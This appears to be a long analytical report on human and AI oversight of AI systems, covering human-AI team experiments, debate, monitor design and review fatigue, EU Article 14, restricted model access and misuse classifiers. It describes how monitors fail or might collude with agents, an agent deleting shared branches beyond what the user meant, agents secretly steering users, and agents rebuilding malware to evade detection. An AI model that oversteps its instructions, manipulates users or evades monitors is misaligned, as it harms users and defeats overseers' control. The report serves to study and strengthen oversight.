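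The rules missed useful human corrections most often in the tasks that matter most for safety. Three rules that relied on different signals or instructions all missed the same 59% or so of these corrections in the deception, sabotage and robot tasks, compared with 3% to 4% in the other tasks. One of these rules measured confidence by how often the AI system repeated its answer. On 39 unsafe robot tasks that people judged correctly, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times, so the rule rated it as certain and did not use the human judgments.

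### Why the first study found larger gains

| | Jain and colleagues | Xu and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Fact-checking | Mixed, including deception | Mixed, mostly safety |
| People alone | 80.6% | 49.9% | 62.5% |
| AI alone | 87.7% | 68.9% | 65.3% |
| Routing against the better member | +1.6 points | +0.4 points | −0.3 points on average |

The type of task explains much of the difference. People can look up a factual claim they doubt, but they can't search for whether an assistant in a transcript is being deceptive. In both later studies, routing helped on web research questions, the closest match to fact-checking. In Xu and colleagues' study, it raised accuracy from 86.7% to 88.3%, the same 1.6-point gain as in the first study, though this gain amounted to only three questions. In Shi and colleagues' study, the best routing rule for Sonnet and unassisted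 people raised accuracy from Sonnet's 81.2% to 86.2%, but Gemini, which started at 89.2%, hardly gained.

Even when low confidence predicts an AI system's errors, routing by confidence helps only if people do better than the AI on the uncertain cases. On the uncertain sentences in the first study, people beat the AI checker by 71.3% to 60.5%. But on the 122 uncertain items in Xu and colleagues' study, the human majority scored 35.2% and GPT-5-mini 37.7%, so low confidence mostly identified questions that were hard for both people and the AI.

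On the deception tasks, GPT-5-mini was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so its confidence didn't help predict even its own errors. The first study had an easier problem because its checker was trained for one task and its confidence was measured over up to 50 runs. It is harder to apply a single confidence scale to many tasks. After Shi and colleagues adjusted confidence scores across all their datasets, the scores still differed from actual accuracy by an average of 14 to 18 points within individual datasets.

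The AI system's lead over people only partly explains these results. The lead was 7 points in the first study, 19 in the second and 3 in the third. The 19-point lead helps explain why Xu and colleagues found so little gain. But in the study by Shi and colleagues, people and AI performed almost equally well and made many complementary errors, and the routing rules still failed on average.

Access to search made a large difference to how well assistants helped people. Shi and colleagues' assistants could not search the web, and on web research questions Sonnet's suggestions lowered people's accuracy by 26.3 points. Part of the fall in the correction rate therefore comes from a poor assistant. The lack of search can't easily explain the fall on unsafe robot plans, which people can judge without it. In Xu and colleagues' study, GPT-5-mini could search when it assisted people, but it still gave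 them answers to accept or reject. Neither later study tested showing people quotations without a verdict, the only help that had clearly worked, so that result still stands for people new to fact-checking.

### Crowd workers, randomisation and hard questions

All three studies used paid online raters. Specialists might do better, as Xu and colleagues say of their graduate-level science questions. Skill matters, since practice alone raised individual accuracy in the first study by more than seven points.

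Lack of effort is a less convincing explanation for over-reliance. Jain and colleagues offered some people a bonus equal to their hourly pay for getting at least 80% of their verdicts right, but the bonus did not significantly raise overall accuracy or reduce over-reliance. The mammogram study showed that professionals are also vulnerable to over-reliance. Expert overseers would probably correct more errors than these raters did, but researchers would still have to test whether wrong suggestions reduce that advantage.

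Some of the raters described as "unassisted" may also have had help. Xu and colleagues let people use AI tools but not rely on them exclusively, and Shi and colleagues don't know who searched the web. If some raters consulted a chatbot, their errors would have overlapped more with the AI system's, and the studies would understate what people can add.

The lack of confirmed random assignment is a more serious problem for Shi and colleagues' findings on assistance. They collected each condition in a separate study with different people, so the groups may have differed in skill. Before reporting the results, they also found and corrected two errors in their data that had distorted the comparison. On web research questions, the unassisted group at first had about seven answers per question and the assisted groups about three, which made unassisted people look better because larger groups vote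 more accurately. On another dataset, their software had discarded 26% of the unassisted answers because of how people typed them.

However, a difference in skill would not easily explain the pattern they found. A weaker group should do worse on all kinds of items, but the assisted groups did better where the AI system was right and worse where it was wrong, as one would expect if people were following its suggestions. Jain and colleagues found the same pattern when they showed different parts of the AI checker's output to separate groups drawn from the same pool of raters.

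*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment, with methods registered in advance, in which 410 participants labelled texts on subjective questions. When they saw labels suggested by an AI system, their own labels moved strongly towards the suggestions. They were no faster, but felt more confident. The AI system looked much more accurate when graded against these labels than against labels from unassisted people. This shows how human review can make an AI system look better without improving it. Because subjective questions may have no single right answer, the experiment can't show that people became less accurate.

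Jain and colleagues used a realistic sample of Gemini's replies, but Shi and colleagues accepted a dataset only if an AI system scored below 70% on a sample of it. They rejected one test of finding hidden flaws in code because the system scored 95.8%, which left little for a human partner to add. The 12.7% of items on which only people were right is therefore not an estimate of how often people could correct an AI system in ordinary use.

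That selection should have made it easier for teams to beat the AI system, so it can't explain why they mostly didn't. It affects the correction rate less because that rate covers only the AI system's errors, but errors on easier tasks might be easier or harder for people to catch.

Some of the answer keys are also doubtful. In the sabotage dataset, the labels seem to be based on whether the sabotage succeeded, not whether the agent behaved suspiciously. Shi and colleagues found a case where assisted people appeared to have wrongly agreed with an AI system that flagged data theft, but the transcript did contain the theft. Labeling errors like this can make a correct AI verdict look like a mistake that people should have caught.

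### Letting AI systems argue with each other

If one AI adviser can lead people to accept its errors, a second could point those errors out. The second system can be a critic that looks for flaws in the first system's work. Shi and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a critic called CriticGPT improved people's performance, but people using it did not outperform the AI alone. Another approach is debate, in which two AI systems defend opposite answers and a judge decides which is right. The hope is that false claims are harder than true ones to defend against a capable opponent.

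The first study included a short form of debate. People saw two outputs from the AI checker, one arguing that a sentence was accurate and the other that it was not. This did not cause over-reliance, but it did not help either, as people scored 64.9% on the uncertain sentences, compared with 67.3% for those without help. Jain and colleagues had not trained the checker to argue both sides, and the two outputs together were so long that people may have ignored them.

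Longer exchanges have produced better results. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate statements about little-known scientific and technological developments, with each copy making three short arguments. Human judges chose between a true and a false statement, read the debate, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). When a single copy argued for one statement, which was false half the time, accuracy stayed about the same (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

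The gain from debate is less impressive than it looks. Judges chose between two options, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. They started at 41.3%, so guessing would have raised their score by almost nine points. Their final score was less than eight points above chance. The 507 judges were also split across five experiments, so each result is based on roughly a hundred people. Groups of judges who took a weighted vote improved from 45.8% to 65.3%.

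Debate also helped more than a single adviser in an earlier experiment. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked people to judge claims about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while a single adviser left it almost unchanged, at 61.4% before and 60.0% after. About half of the people who started with the right answer switched when the adviser argued for a false one. But the adviser argued for the wrong answer about half the time, much more often than a good AI assistant would be wrong. Both experiments are therefore stronger evidence that debate protects people from an unreliable adviser than that it beats an ordinary assistant.

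Neither experiment found that human judges were better than AI judges. Rahman and colleagues' AI judges, which imitated people with different backgrounds and beliefs, scored 78.5% after debate, compared with 70.1% for the human judges. In one of Carro and colleagues' tests, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after it read the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. Debate made people more accurate than they were alone, but a suitable AI judge could still do better.

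AI judges may have learned some of the answers in training, which wouldn't help them on questions that nobody has settled. Debate would also have to work when the debaters are much more capable than the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a study that compared four kinds of oversight in games. Debate succeeded most often for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the system being overseen, but all four succeeded less often as that system grew stronger.

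## Where to place people in an oversight process

When an AI system checks outputs more accurately alone than with a person's help, removing the person makes sense only if they were there to raise accuracy. People can also catch errors that AI checks share, take responsibility for decisions, and decide what an AI system should do or stop it. An arrangement that serves one of these purposes well may serve another badly.

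### Four reasons to include a person

The experiments most weaken the claim that adding a person improves decisions. Human-AI teams usually scored below their better member, and choosing between human and AI verdicts on safety tasks gained almost nothing. A person may still improve decisions if they are more accurate than the AI system or know something it doesn't. But an employer who gives this reason for including a person needs results from its own task that compare the team with the current AI system working alone.

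A person can be a useful check even if they are much less accurate overall than the AI checks. They only have to catch some of the errors that the AI checks miss, in a process that doesn't let them undo too many of the AI's correct catches. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that AI systems reviewing clinical notes were particularly bad at noticing missing information. In an experiment it cites, doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages caught omissions about as often as factual errors, though only a quarter to a third of each. The doctors and the AI systems did different tasks, so this is a rough comparison. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues warn in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) that AI monitors may also share blind spots with the AI agents they watch, or even collude with them.

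However accurate a decision process is, the people affected may want someone who can explain its decisions, reverse them and answer for them. But people can only answer for what they control. A reviewer with thirty seconds per case controls very little, while the manager who chose the AI system and decided how many reviewers to hire controls a lot. The need for someone to answer for decisions is therefore at least as strong a reason to make a senior person responsible for the process as it is to put a reviewer on every case.

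Someone also needs the authority to decide what the AI system is for. Accuracy can't be measured until somebody has settled what counts as right. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a coding agent that was asked to "clean up old branches" (separate versions of the code). The agent tried to delete branches on a shared server, although the user may have meant only those on their own computer. Anthropic has built an AI check to block such actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. Users can know what they meant even if they are no better than the check at spotting dangerous commands.

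The value of having the authority to stop a system is hard to judge from ordinary results, because a hospital, for example, might never need to use that authority. Pistillo and colleagues want AI companies to disclose which decisions they reserve for people, such as starting a large training run, deploying a model or weakening the oversight of AI agents. The case for this disclosure doesn't depend on people making these decisions more accurately than AI would.

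### A worked example of monitoring

Suppose, with invented figures, that AI agents take 10,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful. An AI monitor flags and blocks 90 of the harmful actions and 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones. A human reviewer then checks all 585 blocked actions, keeping 80% of the harmful ones blocked and releasing 90% of the harmless ones.

| Arrangement | Harmful actions stopped | Harmless actions blocked | Human reviews |
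|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor alone | 90 | 495 | 0 |
| One reviewer can release a flagged action | 72 | 50 | 585 |
| Two reviewers must agree to release it | 86 | 94 | about 1,050 |
| Monitor blocks all flags, reviewer checks 585 random others | 90 or 91 | 553 | 585 |

With one reviewer, the process stops 18 fewer harmful actions than the monitor would alone, but it blocks about 445 fewer harmless ones. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to let a harmful action through than to block a harmless one.

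Checking random unflagged actions finds almost no harmful ones. Only ten of the 9,415 unflagged actions are harmful, so a sample of 585 contains 0.6 of them on average, and the reviewer catches 0.5. The reviewer also blocks about 58 harmless actions by mistake.

### Who has the final word

In the example, letting the reviewer release actions is worthwhile if missing a harmful action is less than about 25 times as bad as blocking a harmless one (445 ÷ 18), ignoring the reviewer's time. A wrongly blocked coding agent can often find another way to do the task, so the block may cause only a short delay. If the harmful action would delete a company's customer database, missing it is probably far more than 25 times as bad as a wrongful block, and the monitor's decision should be final.

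A better monitor also weakens the case for letting a person release actions. Anthropic found that its AI check blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of actions that went beyond what the user wanted. At those rates, the monitor in the example would stop 83 harmful actions and block 40 harmless ones. The same reviewer would then let 17 harmful actions through to free 36 harmless ones, or about two for each harmful one instead of 25. (The 17% comes from only 52 actions, so the real rate could be quite different.)

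Stopping an action and releasing one can follow different rules. If either the monitor or a person can stop an action, adding a person never reduces the number of harmful actions stopped, though it takes time and may block more harmless ones. Releasing an action can require more agreement. If two reviewers must both agree to release it, and their errors are independent, the process stops 86 harmful actions but requires about 460 extra reviews. Reviewers tend to find the same cases hard, so the real gain would be smaller.

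The right person to ask also depends on the question. If the monitor flags an action because it's unclear what the user wanted, the user can answer. But a quick click from the user adds little protection if the action is dangerous whatever they wanted. Claude Code puts some actions, such as sending secrets outside the organisation, in a category that its AI check should never approve. A user who still wants to take such an action has to leave the mode that uses this check or run the command personally.

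Organisations also have to decide whether an agent keeps running while a person reviews its case. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which a monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later. The agent's run ended 2.5 hours after that. Pausing an agent automatically until someone decides would prevent further harm during the wait, but would delay harmless work after every false alarm.

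### Which cases reach a person

In the example, about 15% of flagged actions are harmful, compared with 0.1% of unflagged ones. A reviewer is therefore about 145 times as likely to find harm in a flagged action as in an unflagged one, and should normally check flagged actions first.

Ordinary review is more useful where errors are common. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates reviews in a US food assistance programme. When the AI system flagged 60% of the errors it could detect, 17 jurisdictions reached the study's target by reviewing only flagged cases, and 25 reached it when ordinary review of other cases was added. When the system flagged all the errors it could detect, these numbers rose to 21 and 27. If one in ten unflagged actions in the agent example were harmful, a random sample of 585 would contain about 58 harmful actions instead of 0.6.

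Random checks can also reveal a type of harm that the monitor never flags, but they do so slowly when harm is rare. In the example, a sample of 585 actions would contain no harmful action about half the time.

AI companies face these choices on a much larger scale. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and people review about 50 of them after AI systems have filtered and summarised the rest. At that pace, reviewing 5,000 flags from one incident would take almost two years. Reviewers could presumably speed up in an emergency, but in ordinary weeks AI systems alone screen nearly all the flagged transcripts. Anthropic has not extensively tested its summaries or its human review.

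Approving individual actions is only one way to oversee an agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites interviews in which developers described setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result afterwards. Setting a limit once can remove many later decisions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes Anthropic's finding that running Claude Code in a sandbox, an environment that limits what the agent can reach, cut permission requests by 84%. The protection then depends on someone configuring the sandbox correctly.

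### Approval fatigue

Coding agents provide the clearest recent data on how people respond when they must approve many actions. Anthropic reported that Claude Code users at one time accepted 93% of permission requests. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the figure was 97% by August 2026.

A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that people are careless. In the monitoring example, a perfect reviewer who saw every action would approve 99% of them. Claude Code's users also rejected 39% of the plans it showed them, though they may have rejected many of those for being unhelpful rather than dangerous.

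To measure attention more directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while the AI check blocked 89%.

| | AI check blocked the command | AI check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Testers stopped 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the AI check missed, a correction rate of about 5%. Choosing the right decision every time the tester and the check disagreed would have stopped 943 commands, 6 more than the check alone. If testers had been able to release commands the check blocked, and had made the same decisions, they would have let 800 dangerous commands through, but a warning from the check might have made them look more carefully.

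These figures probably understate what a careful developer would catch, because the testers weren't working on their own code. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how many harmless ones the check would block. Anthropic has a commercial interest in letting its agent run without interruptions, but it recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

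Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is a plausible explanation for the drop, although testers who approve everything quickly would also reach 50 requests sooner.

People often respond to frequent approval requests by turning them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents involving agents and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of the reports, users had allowed actions without being asked. According to Anthropic figures in Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% by their 750th session. But *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. Some may have stopped approving each step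 because they prefer to watch the work and intervene when it goes wrong.

Overseeing an AI system may weaken the skills that oversight requires. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, summarise this as "oversight degrades the overseer". People who hand work to AI get less practice at the work and know less about its current state, so they are least prepared when something unusual happens. One objection is that users will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent's user must authorise actions and keep track of a plan while the agent carries it out. They also warn that if developers train agents on approvals from tired users, the agents may learn to produce plans that are easy to approve.

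Sending more cases to a tired reviewer can let more harm through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates a reviewer who makes no mistakes on the first 25 cases, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further case until reliability reaches 20%. In the simulation, 42% of dangerous actions got through when the reviewer saw 64% of proposed actions, but 57% got through when the reviewer saw all of them, because harmless cases had used up the reviewer's attention. An attacker could exploit this by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones.

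Turan's formula implies that one person reviewing all 585 flags in the worked example would recognise only about 26% of the harmful actions. The process would stop about 23 of them, compared with 72 if the reviewer kept recognising 80%. Turan assumed the shape of this decline instead of measuring it in people, so organisations shouldn't treat 25 cases as a real limit. They need to find out when their own reviewers start to miss more. They can then divide the work among more people, schedule breaks or reduce the number of false alarms, all of which cost money or risk missing more harm.

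Removing the requests altogether has a different drawback. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that the main alternative in commercial agents is often an AI reviewer that users have little or no control over. It may be more accurate than a tired user, but it can also take away the user's authority to decide what they want. Letting users write the reviewer's rules would preserve some of that authority without asking them to approve every action. Anthropic's check partly allows this, since users can specify which systems it should trust and which kinds of action it should block.

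### What the reviewer sees, and when

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI system's. This keeps the reviewers' errors more independent of the system's, which matters if they are meant to be a separate check. In Shi and colleagues' study of safety tasks, people who saw AI suggestions had a much lower correction rate than those who didn't.

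But having people judge a case before they see the AI's analysis takes longer and doesn't always lead to the best final decision. Doctors in the trial by Everett and colleagues scored slightly higher when they saw the AI's analysis first, and clinicians in several other studies stuck with too many of their own wrong initial answers. Judging first is therefore most useful when the process records the person's original answer and uses it separately. A hospital that only wants the doctor's best final answer might do better to show the AI's analysis at the start.

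Reviewers also need evidence they can evaluate, like the quotations that helped people check facts. For a coding agent, the equivalent would be showing what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py". The command looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains. A list of the files the command would change would be more useful than the command alone, though someone has to build that display and the reviewer has to read it.

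Even a good description of an action may not be enough to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the necessary information may lie outside the action. For example, reading a customer list and sending an email may each be harmless, but together they can leak the list. A reviewer who sees related actions as a group is more likely to notice this. But group review means the agent must either wait for approval of the whole group or act before the review.

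The agent's own explanation is riskier evidence because it may persuade the reviewer to accept a bad action. For this reason, Anthropic hides the agent's messages from its AI check, which performed worse when it saw both those messages and the results of the agent's earlier actions. People may have the same problem. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, participants chose the option their AI agent was secretly promoting. How much of this was persuasion depends on how often they would have chosen it without the agent.

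### How to test the process

The most direct way to test whether reviewers notice harm is to plant errors. US airport security adds images of weapons that aren't there to screeners' X-ray displays, and clinical laboratories process samples whose results are already known to the people testing the laboratory. Pistillo and colleagues propose that AI companies do the same with flawed code and flawed proposals from agents. Their employer, Apollo Research, has tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's AI monitors this way, but they found no published test of the people who review what those monitors flag.

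The planted errors should resemble real ones, including errors that the AI monitor misses, because a reviewer who catches 80% of obvious errors might catch none of the ones the monitor misses. The test also needs many planted errors. If a reviewer catches 80 out of 100, the 95% confidence interval for their true catch rate is roughly 72% to 88%, but with only ten errors the interval would be much wider. People who suspect a test may be more careful than usual, so the results may overstate how much they catch in ordinary work.

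Overall accuracy is a poor measure when harm is rare. A reviewer who approved all 10,000 actions in the example would be right 99% of the time and stop nothing. The correction rate shows whether the person catches what the AI system misses. An AI-only baseline also shows where the person makes results worse, provided the test includes harmless actions and counts how many each arrangement blocks. In the example, a test without the baseline would show that the process stops 72 harmful actions but not that the monitor alone would have stopped 90.

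One test before deployment isn't enough, because people change how they use an AI system as they get used to it. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials and found that only 51 dealt with such changes. They separate several effects, which an invented example can illustrate. After three months, four groups of reviewers catch the following shares of harmful cases:

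| Reviewers' experience | Harmful cases caught |
|---|---|
| Never had AI help | 60% |
| Have AI help for the first time today | 75% |
| Have had AI help throughout | 65% |
| Had AI help until today, now without it | 50% |

AI help immediately improves performance by 15 points, but habituation reduces that gain to 5 points after three months. Reviewers who lose access do 10 points worse than those who never had it, a difference Wang and Baiocchi call the skilling effect. A one-day trial would measure only the immediate gain. Researchers can measure all of these effects by randomly assigning some reviewers to have AI help throughout, some to have none, and others to start or stop at different times. This design takes longer and needs more reviewers than a simple comparison.

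Frequent testing can also harm the people being tested. Mitchell and colleagues suggest using missed errors to decide when a reviewer needs a break, a different task or more training, but warn that employers could use the same data to monitor and punish staff. They also want reviewers to have no stake in approving the AI system's work. For example, a developer who needs a coding agent to finish by Friday has more reason to approve its requests than a separate reviewer does.

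### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many used in areas such as hiring and education. Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight must fit the system's risks, level of autonomy and the setting in which people use it.

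The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output, and detect and address unexpected behaviour. They must also be able to ignore or reverse its output, and to stop it safely. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a public place, at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for police, migration, border control and asylum authorities if they consider it disproportionate.

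Article 14 also requires providers to enable overseers "to remain aware" of automation bias, its term for the tendency to automatically rely or over-rely on an AI system's output. But awareness may not change what people do, since warnings didn't prevent over-reliance in the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch and doesn't mention planted errors or an AI-only baseline, although standards that accompany the law could cover these.

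Lawmakers have postponed these duties, partly because those standards are late. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) applies them from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. Systems already in use by those dates are covered only if their design later changes significantly. However, providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes. A private company could therefore keep using an older hiring system outside these rules until its design changes significantly.

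### Two criticisms of human oversight

Requiring human oversight may even make it easier to adopt a bad system. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argued that people often can't do what oversight policies require, so the policies create a false sense of security and legitimise flawed systems. Green wanted agencies to show that an algorithm is appropriate, and that the proposed oversight works, before they adopt it.

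A defender of Article 14 can reply that human oversight is meant in particular for risks that remain after the Act's other requirements are applied, so it isn't offered as a substitute for other safeguards. The power to override or stop a system can also help even if reviewers miss many errors. These points answer the claim that such rules are useless. But Green's criticism still applies when an organisation cites a reviewer as proof of safety without testing what the reviewer catches, and the results from coding agents are a strong reason to test.

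The writer Cory Doctorow is more concerned with how oversight affects the person doing it. In *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI* (2026), he uses "centaur" for a person assisted by a machine and "reverse centaur" for a person who must assist one. Examples of reverse centaurs include a warehouse worker who must keep to a pace set by an algorithm, a programmer who must review an impossible amount of AI-written code, and a junior employee whose main job is to take the blame when an AI system fails.

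The worked example shows how a reviewer could end up in this position. Reviewing 585 flags takes about 49 hours at five minutes each, which is more than a normal working week, but only about five hours at thirty seconds each. An employer that wants to save money has a reason to choose the faster pace and still hold the reviewer responsible for anything they miss.

One reply is that the job doesn't have to work this way. A radiologist who reads scans in an order chosen by an AI system can still take as long as needed and reject its findings. Doctorow's distinction is most useful for asking who controls the pace and who bears the blame. Limiting caseloads, giving reviewers real power to stop the system and making managers answer for understaffing would address much of the objection. These changes would also reduce the savings that made the AI system attractive.

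### The case against full autonomy

*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) argues for a firmer limit. It distinguishes systems that pursue objectives people have set, systems that also adapt to changes in their environment, and systems that develop their own objectives. It calls a system fully autonomous if it develops its own objectives without responsible human oversight. A coding agent that finishes an assigned task alone is autonomous AI in this report's sense, but not fully autonomous in the paper's.

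Their most serious argument is that a system able to replace its objectives could adopt one that threatens humanity. They add that AI systems learn prejudice and deception from human data, and that hidden behaviour may appear only after deployment. They oppose ever lifting the limit because they think some of these arguments will always apply.

The argument about human faults is weaker than the one about objectives, because human overseers can be prejudiced and deceptive too. It supports independent checks by people or other AI systems, but it doesn't show that a person must approve each decision.

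Another objection is that human oversight will become unnecessary once AI systems are aligned. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated the advances this would require, and that systems in use now need oversight. Even with perfectly aligned systems, someone would have to decide whose intentions they should follow, and people could change their minds about what they want.

Competition is a more practical objection to human control. Pistillo and colleagues report that Claude sessions at Anthropic spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input. That delay makes companies unlikely to preserve human control voluntarily, but it doesn't show that giving up control is safe. It is a reason to hold all companies to the same rule, and to ask people to make fewer decisions so that the rule causes less delay.

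The case against full autonomy is therefore strongest for three powers: setting an AI system's objectives, authorising irreversible actions, and stopping the system. People can keep these powers while AI monitors check most individual actions. To use these powers well, people need accurate information about what the system is doing. Much of it will come from other AI systems, whose reliability people also have to test.

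## Overseeing the people who direct AI

Most of the oversight described so far assumes that the person wants a good result and that the AI system may get it wrong. When the person has a harmful aim, asking for their approval more often does not protect the victims. In the 2025 intrusions, the attackers themselves approved each step. In a later operation that Anthropic links to Russian espionage, AI agents rebuilt the group's malware whenever security products detected it, and the human operator stepped in mainly to refine the agents' instructions.

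Someone else therefore has to oversee the user and the AI system together. This is usually the company that runs the model, though it can also be a government or the user's employer.

### Limiting who gets a model

The simplest control is to withhold the model from most people. In April 2026, Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company gave access to 11 partners, such as Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

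The aim was to give defenders time to fix flaws before attackers had similar models. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and the company was inviting about 150 more organisations. The value of the delay depends on how many of these flaws their owners fix in time.

The limit failed on the day Anthropic announced the programme, when a handful of people in a private online forum got into the model, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that one of them worked as or for an Anthropic contractor, and that the group used leaked information about the company's practices to guess where the model was. They did not use the model for cyberattacks.

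Each new organisation adds staff and contractors who could leak access. If each had a 1% chance of a leak in a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak would be about 39% with 50 organisations and 87% with 200.

A company can also give people a model's results without giving them the model. Since August 2026, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security tool have been able to scan their code with Claude Mythos 5. The tool gives them a list of flaws and suggested fixes, and a person must approve each fix. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much safer than direct access, because a user can't steer the model towards writing an attack. But an attacker could also use a list of unfixed flaws, so the tool is safest when customers scan only code they own. It is hard to guarantee this for open-source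 software, because anyone can copy the code.

### Identity checks

Security professionals who need more than this can apply for fewer restrictions. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access. Applicants prove who they are, describe their security work and commit to certain account protections. Individuals can apply only for the level called Defense Access. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applicants for the highest level. According to SecurityBrief UK, OpenAI has a similar scheme in which verified users get fewer refusals on approved tasks.

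These checks make it easier to ban or prosecute someone who misuses a model, which may deter some people. But they can't establish what an applicant intends to do, and an employee of an approved organisation may not share its intentions.

They also don't help if the attacker is using someone else's account. In one case, criminals stole an API key, a code that lets software use an AI account, and used it to attack other organisations for roughly three weeks. The verification programme now makes such keys expire after seven days, and Defense Access users must stop using them by 15 December 2026. A seven-day limit would have cut those criminals off within a week, unless they could steal the replacement key too. According to Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access*, theft also makes investigations harder because the trail leads first to the account's owner.

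### Refusals and rerouting

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It has the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but adds classifiers, separate AI systems that check for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. They also check for attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. When a classifier detects such a request, the user is notified and a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, so legitimate users still get an answer.

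Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) puts the share of sessions affected at under 5%. If the share were exactly 5%, one session in 10,000 were an attempt at serious misuse, and the classifiers caught every attempt, 499 of every 500 rerouted sessions would be harmless. Such a broad filter is tolerable only because rerouting is only a minor inconvenience for most users.

Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets around all the safeguards, and found none. But the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic thinks preventing every such method is probably impossible, and wants to make them slow and costly enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them widely.

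Weaker models can also be dangerous. The attackers in Anthropic's September 2026 report used the company's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no misuse of Fable or Mythos among those cases, apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities. This may mean that the safeguards work, but Fable was on sale for less than three of the nine months the report covers.

Classifiers that examine single requests, like reviewers who see one action at a time, can miss a harmful project that someone has split into harmless-looking parts. For example, an attacker might ask separately for a list of a company's servers, a program that tests passwords and a way to move large files, all of which a network administrator might also request.

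### Monitoring use and closing accounts

To catch attacks spread over many requests, Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable and Mythos models for 30 days. Investigators can then look at a user's requests together and close the account if they find a pattern of misuse. An attacker can respond by using several accounts, though identity checks make this harder. An attacker can also use several companies' models, so that no company sees the whole project. Anthropic shares some of what it learns with authorities and other companies, but this helps only after someone has noticed part of the attack.

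Thirty days of records would have covered the period in which the criminals used the stolen key. But if investigators learned of an operation two months after it began, the first month of records would normally be gone unless someone had already flagged them. Keeping records longer would help these investigations, though it would also expose more of everyone else's work.

### Removing dangerous knowledge in training

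A company can monitor and block requests only when it runs the model itself. Once it publishes the weights, the files that let others run and modify the model on their own computers, nobody can recall the copies, and users can remove the safeguards. Some open-weight models have few safeguards to begin with. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and that it helped with offensive hacking without refusing.

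For its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot tried to limit the hacking ability itself. It had traced the model's hacking skill to security material in its training data and to security exercises in its reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). It removed both and kept general programming. It then tested whether the model could exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software when given the source code, a short hint and three attempts. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results.

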